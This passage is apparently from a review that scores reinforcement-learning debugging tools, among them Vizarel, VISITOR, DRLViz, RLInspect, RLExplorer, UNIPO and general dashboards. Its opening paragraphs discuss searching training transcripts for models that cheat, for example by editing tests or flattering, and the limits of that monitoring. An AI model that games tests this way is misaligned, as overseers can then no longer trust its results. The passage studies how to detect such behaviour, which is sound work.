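Missed cases are much harder to find. If the user reads 100 of the 933 unflagged attempts and finds no cheating, the true rate among the unflagged attempts could still be as high as 3%, or about 28 attempts, which is more than the search caught. Comparisons between checkpoints can also mislead. If a newer checkpoint writes longer explanations and the search flags long explanations more often, cheating will seem to have increased even if only the style has changed. So the user should check a random sample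 of attempts from each checkpoint, without knowing which checkpoint wrote them.

Finding one problem this way shows that the search can work, but measuring its accuracy requires transcripts that people have labelled independently. The result applies only to similar transcripts and questions, because a model that reliably spots edited tests may be much worse at recognising flattery.

Accurate summaries might not help much either, since summaries distracted the AI investigator in the auditing experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues. People may be less suggestible, but a list of neatly named clusters makes it easy to stop looking for anything else.

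### Scores

The scores apply to TensorBoard, W&B and MLflow together, unless the reason given refers to one of them. "Partial" means the tool can do the job only if the user has prepared for it or corrects for a known weakness. "Untested" means the functions exist, but the evidence above doesn't show whether they work for this purpose.

| What is judged | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboards: describing training | Good | They plot any logged number and keep it with the settings of the run |
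| Dashboards: describing behaviour | Partial | They can hold clips and tables of states, but only those the training program sent |
| Dashboards: comparing training methods | Partial | They compare many runs at once, but W&B's menus lack the interquartile mean and bootstrap intervals, and its default is the mean |
| Dashboards: comparing two agents | Poor | They don't put both agents in the same situation or create altered levels, so two agents with equal returns look alike |
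| Dashboards: building new views | Good | Custom charts or plug-ins cover most needs, though linking views by state takes extra work |
| Dashboards: finding a change to training | Untested | Charts of settings cover only what someone has already varied |
| Dashboards: truth of the picture | Partial | W&B keeps the full record, but its line can hide a short collapse |
| Dashboards: success in use | Partial | Idowu and colleagues found far fewer errors in looking up past runs, but didn't test diagnosis |
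| Transcript viewers: describing behaviour | Good | The user can read every message and tool call in order |
| Transcript viewers: searching and clustering | Untested | The results depend on a language model's judgement, so the user has to check a sample for each new question |

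## How tools built for reinforcement learning score

Users of general dashboards have to log what an agent did and connect it with the reward themselves. Tools built for reinforcement learning do much of that work for them. Vizarel, VISITOR and DRLViz help users explore recorded episodes. RLInspect and RLExplorer monitor training, and UNIPO teaches how the algorithms for training language models work.

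All six tools show things that a return curve can't. It is much less clear whether they help people reach better conclusions. Only the papers on VISITOR, DRLViz and RLExplorer report watching people use the tools, and the three studies had 26 participants in total.

### Exploring recorded episodes

Vizarel starts from a checkpoint, generates as many rollouts as the user asks for, and displays them in views called viewports. Some viewports follow an episode through time, with a line for each number in the state and a picture of the current step. Others show the replay buffer as a map on which similar states lie close together. The viewports are linked, so selecting a point on the map brings up the episode it came from. If the user circles several points, Vizarel draws a histogram of the agent's actions in those states. Another viewport highlights the numbers that vary most across the selected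 points.

These links are Vizarel's main advantage over a general dashboard. Suppose a user makes rollouts on levels where the coin lies on a ledge. They can circle the states near the ledge, see whether the agent jumps there, and watch what happens next. But they have to create those levels themselves. They would also have to examine two agents one at a time, because the papers on Vizarel don't describe a side-by-side view.

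For games played from images, *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Deshpande, 2020) bases the map on features from the agent's own network instead of raw pixels. This can help with small objects, since a network that has learned to detect coins may separate two states that differ only in the coin's position. But the right-goer's network may have learned to ignore the coin, and its map could then place those two states at the same point. The features also change during training, so a state can move on the map even if the agent still acts the same way in it.

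Deshpande also surveyed people who use reinforcement learning, although the survey was unfinished when the thesis appeared. Respondents rated how much Vizarel would help them, and the average scores out of 10 were 7.5 for finding bugs, 7.0 for finding improvements, and 8.0 for checking that an algorithm works as intended. The thesis doesn't give the number of respondents. The scores also measure how much people expected Vizarel to help, and in the Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues, people gave one of their highest ratings to an explanation that barely helped them. A better test, which Deshpande left for future work, would be to give people debugging tasks and compare their results with Vizarel and with existing tools.

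Vizarel is at least quick to use. For a HalfCheetah agent, rollouts took two minutes, building the viewports took 45 seconds, and logging added about as much overhead as TensorBoard.

Metz, Bykovets and colleagues interviewed experts before settling on the design of *VISITOR* (2023). The experts mostly judged agents by metrics and by watching videos, and none regularly used explanation methods such as heat maps. VISITOR therefore adds to the reward curve and the video instead of replacing them. It places the states from several agents' or checkpoints' episodes on one shared map, so users don't have to compare positions across separate maps. The map is linked to a reward chart, a picture of the current step, and the agent's action probabilities. VISITOR is meant to work in any environment, whereas DQNViz, an earlier tool for Atari agents, handles movement in only one dimension.

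One of VISITOR's views is designed to show where agents' paths diverge. It merges states that are nearly the same, bundles the paths between them, and marks the points where paths split or join. On levels with a moved coin, the coin-seeker and the right-goer should share a path until they reach the ledge and then split. DISAGREEMENTS does something similar, but VISITOR works from recorded episodes, so it can't return an agent to the split to see what it would have done there.

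A split doesn't prove that two policies differ. Rollouts from a single agent can split if it samples its actions. Two episodes with the coin in different places can also split if VISITOR has merged states that only looked alike. A user should therefore first load two sets of rollouts from one agent to see how many splits appear by chance.

VISITOR can also plot the critic's estimates against the rewards the agent went on to collect, the check that Vizarel's walkthrough lacked. But Metz and colleagues describe those future rewards as a plain total. If VISITOR doesn't discount them, a critic trained with discounting can look wrong even when its estimates are correct. For example, if an agent will earn 1 point at each of the next 100 steps, the plain total is 100, but the correct estimate with $\gamma = 0.99$ is about 63.

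Eight experts tested VISITOR. Six used an early version and four used an improved one, with two people taking part both times. They had about 20 minutes for each of three Atari games, and Metz and colleagues counted how many of them found what there was to find:

| Game | What there was to find | Experts who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Key events, such as the ball breaking through the wall | 8 of 8 |
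| Breakout | Narrow misses, where a slightly wrong last move lost the ball | 6 of 8 |
| Breakout | A change that prevents some of those misses | 6 of 8 |
| Seaquest | The skill of surfacing for oxygen, which early checkpoints lacked | 4 of 5 |
| Seaquest | The need to collect divers before refilling | 2 of 5 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | The point where the agents stop collecting reward, and the reason | 6 of 6 |

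In Breakout, always taking the most probable action instead of sampling one prevents misses. Six of the eight experts identified this change, which is encouraging, but with so few people the true success rate could be anywhere from 35% to 97%. There was also no comparison group. The experts relied heavily on the reward chart and the pictures, and they used the map so little in the first round that Metz and colleagues redesigned it. A reward curve next to a video player might have done nearly as well.

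The experts' ratings are weaker evidence. The average score for comparing agents rose from 4.4 to 6.0 out of 7 after the redesign, but the second figure comes from two people, neither of whom had rated the first version.

### Reading an agent's memory

Some agents need to remember what they have seen. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) studies one that plays a version of the video game Doom. The agent has to collect green armour, red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere, in that order, and dies if it picks up an item too early. It sees only what is in front of it, so it keeps a memory of 128 numbers, which it updates at every step.

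DRLViz draws an agent's memory as a heat map, with a row for each number in the memory and a column for each of up to 525 steps. Timelines below the heat map show events, such as when an item was in view. Users can drag a timeline over the heat map to look for rows that change at the same moments as the events. They can also sort the rows, for example by how much they change, and replay what the agent saw.

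Three experts each explored the agent for 35 minutes after a ten-minute demonstration. One noticed a row that turned from blue to orange when the green armour came into view and stayed orange, and took this to mean that the agent had seen the green armour. In another episode, the row stayed grey while no armour was in view. The expert realised that the red armour had been visible at the start of the first episode, and concluded that the row responded to armour in general.

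Checking the idea against other episodes was good practice, but it still relied on correlation. Jaunet and colleagues accept that such findings are hypotheses to test outside DRLViz. Some would be easy to test. For example, another expert found two rows that changed just before the agent picked up the health pack and then stayed the same. The expert thought these rows made the agent go for the sphere next. An experimenter could set both rows to their later values at the start of an episode. If the expert was right, the agent should head for the sphere too early and die.

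The expert who found those two rows had designed the agent and its task and was the main collaborator on DRLViz, so at most two of the three participants were outsiders. All three liked the map of memory states but found it hard to zoom in on part of the memory.

Jaunet and colleagues ran one experiment on an agent's memory, using an easier game about collecting health packs. They set the less active half of the 512-number memory to zero. Over 100 episodes, the agent survived for 494 steps on average, compared with 504 with its full memory. The agent could therefore do without that half, but it might have done just as well if they had zeroed a random half instead, so the experiment doesn't show that activity is a good guide to importance.

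DRLViz also has a measure of the agent's uncertainty that is easy to misread. It subtracts the variance of the action probabilities from 1 and presents the result on a scale from 0 (sure) to 1 (unsure). This agent has five actions. If it is completely certain, one probability is 1 and the others are 0, so the variance is

$$\frac{(1-0.2)^2 + 4 \times (0-0.2)^2}{5} = 0.16$$

This formula gives a completely certain agent a score of 0.84, which a user could easily mistake for serious doubt. Users can still compare scores between steps, since a higher score means more doubt.

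### Looking for faults in training

RLInspect puts all its plots of a training run on a single web page. One useful plot shows both the states where the agent was exploring and those where it took its best-rated action, so a user can see which areas it has hardly explored. RLInspect doesn't replay the agent's behaviour, though, so a user who notices something odd in a plot has to look elsewhere to find out what the agent was doing.

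RLInspect's measure of confidence is unreliable. The tool converts the agent's action values into probabilities with a softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each value and divides each result by their total. It then subtracts the entropy of these probabilities from 1. The entropy is 1 if all actions are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. Kalra and colleagues offer a proof that the result approaches 1 as training succeeds, but they assume that raising the value of the best action makes the agent more confident. Confidence may not increase if the values of the other actions rise as well.

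The coin-seeker is a counterexample. Six steps from the coin, its value was 9.51 for a step towards the coin and 9.32 for a step the wrong way. If these are its only actions, the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.547 and 0.453, and the confidence is 0.006. Yet the agent has mastered the game and always takes the better action. If the coin were worth 1,000 points instead of 10, the agent would behave the same way, but its confidence would be almost exactly 1. The measure depends on the scale of the rewards, so it can't show that training has finished.

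RLInspect also removes outliers from the rewards before it averages them. This makes the curve steadier, but if an agent that normally earns 100 per episode earns nothing for ten episodes, RLInspect may remove those ten from the average.

The only demonstration is the pole-balancing agent, and the explanation of its decline is doubtful. Kalra and colleagues blame vanishing gradients, but they report that the agent's confidence started to fall at episode 650, before the gradients vanished between episodes 666 and 672. The vanishing gradients may have worsened the decline, but they can't have started it. Nobody tested the diagnosis by fixing the gradients and retraining, and no users took part.

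RLExplorer does more of the interpretation for the user by running automatic checks and printing warnings. For example, it first tries random actions in the environment and warns that the task is too easy if they easily reach the maximum reward. During training, it measures how much the network's output changes between updates for the same batch of states, since a large jump suggests unstable learning. In the last fifth of training, it checks whether the agent is stuck at a low reward. Each warning gives the likely cause and a remedy to try, so a beginner doesn't have to know which plot to look at.

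Bouchoucha and colleagues set the default limits for these checks by trial and error and with experts' help. A limit that suits one game may be wrong for another, and nine of the 11 faulty programs in their forum test were for balancing a pole. Users can change the limits, but they need to know when a limit is wrong.

Of the six tools, RLExplorer has the best evidence from users. Bouchoucha and colleagues planted faults in a program and gave 15 practitioners an hour-long session each. The practitioners found 3.6 times as many faults with RLExplorer as they did by debugging manually. Unlike the studies of VISITOR and DRLViz, this one counted correct answers both with and without the tool.

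The figure of 3.6 depends on which faults the makers planted, because RLExplorer finds only faults its checks cover. It also comes from a comparison with manual debugging, so RLExplorer's advantage over another tool that records the same data could be much smaller.

An agent can be flawed even when RLExplorer gives no warnings. The right-goer's program works correctly. It explores, updates its network on time and earns the full reward, so RLExplorer would have no basis for distinguishing it from the coin-seeker.

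### Teaching how language models are trained

UNIPO is mainly a teaching tool, so the fairest test is whether people understand the algorithms better after using it. It reads the log of a training run and comes with five example runs, in which a small language model learned to solve maths problems using REINFORCE, PPO, GRPO, DAPO or Dr. GRPO. Students start with a circular chart of the whole run and click on a step to see the prompts and the model's answers. The answers are split into tokens (words or parts of words), coloured green if the update will make them more likely and pink if it will make them less likely. Clicking on a token opens the algorithm's formula with the numbers filled in.

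This suits GRPO well because GRPO's results can be surprising. In its usual form, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If three of four answers are right, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four are right, every advantage is 0, as with the arithmetic puzzle that the model solved in every sample. A student who expects correct answers to turn green can click on a white token and see that it is white because its advantage is 0.

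UNIPO can also display two algorithms' formulas together and colour the parts that differ. For example, students can see that DAPO skips groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. The comparison doesn't show which algorithm trains a better model. Cho and colleagues compared formulas because each algorithm draws its prompts in a different order, so matching the steps of two runs is impractical.

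The explanations need as much checking as the numbers. One of the paper's two scenarios includes a claim that the standard formulas don't support. In it, a researcher reads in UNIPO that a long answer among short ones dominates a group's update in DAPO, and that Dr. GRPO removes this bias. DAPO divides a group's total by the number of tokens in the group, while Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, and neither division changes how much one answer counts relative to another in the same group. If one answer has 700 tokens and three others have 100 each, the long answer contributes 70% of the tokens under both algorithms. The algorithms differ between groups, because DAPO gives each token less weight when its group contains more tokens.

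Both scenarios are invented, and Cho and colleagues report no study with learners. A teacher could run one by randomly assigning half a class to use UNIPO and the other half to read a page with the same formulas and examples. All the students would then predict which of several new groups of answers will change the model. The test should include a question about answer length, to find out whether UNIPO's explanation misleads people.

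### Who has extended the tools

Users can extend all six tools. Vizarel's design allows for plug-ins, RLInspect accepts new analyses, and RLExplorer accepts new checks, which users write and switch on. VISITOR can plot any extra number the environment reports. DRLViz needs some new code for each environment, because its timelines use facts about the game. UNIPO is the simplest to extend, because users can add an algorithm by describing it in a data file, without changing any code.

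These are good designs, but their makers provided the examples. Jaunet and colleagues loaded an agent that fights enemies in Doom, and Metz and colleagues loaded the movements of a medical instrument in simulated operations. These examples show that the tools can handle more than one task, but not that an outsider could adapt them using only the documentation.

The Vizarel survey, the most direct evidence from outsiders, is discouraging. Respondents asked for a documented way to load their agents and more detail on creating plug-ins. Deshpande also wrote that the method for sharing plug-ins wasn't settled yet. These gaps matter more for Vizarel than they would for the other tools because its makers criticised existing tools for having too little generative power.

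The evidence that these tools lead to better training is no stronger. Deshpande and colleagues end their walkthrough by suggesting that the user make changes and retrain, but they report no retrained agent. The experts who found a remedy in Breakout came closer, but they changed how a trained agent picks its actions, not how it learns. RLExplorer's main result is the number of faults people found. Finding faults is a step towards better training, but the count doesn't measure whether training improved.

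A user also needs software that still runs. Jaunet and colleagues published DRLViz's code and a limited demonstration, Metz and colleagues gave a web address for VISITOR, and Cho and colleagues released UNIPO as open source. Vizarel's release was still only planned in December 2020. A link in a paper is little evidence that a tool is maintained, and older tools can break. In 2022, Gym, a widely used interface between agents and environments, began returning five values at each step instead of four, so a tool written for four values fails with newer versions unless someone has updated it.

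Before spending a week learning one of these tools, a user should install it, reproduce its makers' example, and load a checkpoint or log from their own agent. The user can judge whether anyone is likely to help if this fails by checking when the code was last changed and how recent bug reports were answered.

### Scores

These tools meet the description criterion more often than any other. None of them gets a "good" for evaluative power, because their makers don't report testing how often the tools raise false alarms. No tool here has been tested for generative power.

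The labels mean the same as they did for the dashboards, and UNIPO's scores are for teaching.

| Tool | Descriptive power | Evaluative power | Generative power | Truth of the picture | Success in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vizarel | Good: links curves to states and episodes | Poor: no view for comparing agents | Untested: survey respondents asked for plug-in instructions | Partial: hides the sign of the TD error | Untested: a survey of expectations |
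| DRLViz | Good, for agents with a memory | Poor: designed for one agent at a time | Untested: the makers adapted it themselves | Partial: shows the real memory, but the uncertainty scale misleads | Untested: three experts formed ideas that nobody checked |
| VISITOR | Good: covers several agents and checkpoints | Partial: shows where paths split, but some splits are chance | Untested: six of eight experts found a remedy, with no comparison group | Partial: future rewards may lack discounting | Partial: eight experts, correct findings counted, no comparison group |
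| RLInspect | Partial: shows training but doesn't replay behaviour | Poor: follows a single run | Untested: no example from an outsider | Poor: confidence depends on the reward scale, and outliers disappear | Untested: no participants |
| RLExplorer | Partial: covers symptoms of known faults | Partial: diagnosed 10 of 12 real faults, but the rate of false alarms is unknown | Untested: suggests remedies, but the tests counted diagnoses | Partial: the limits may not suit every task | Partial: 15 people found 3.6 times as many planted faults |
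| UNIPO | Good: shows the numbers behind each token's update | Partial: compares formulas, not results | Untested: no example from an outsider | Partial: the numbers come from the log, but one explanation is wrong | Untested: two invented scenarios |
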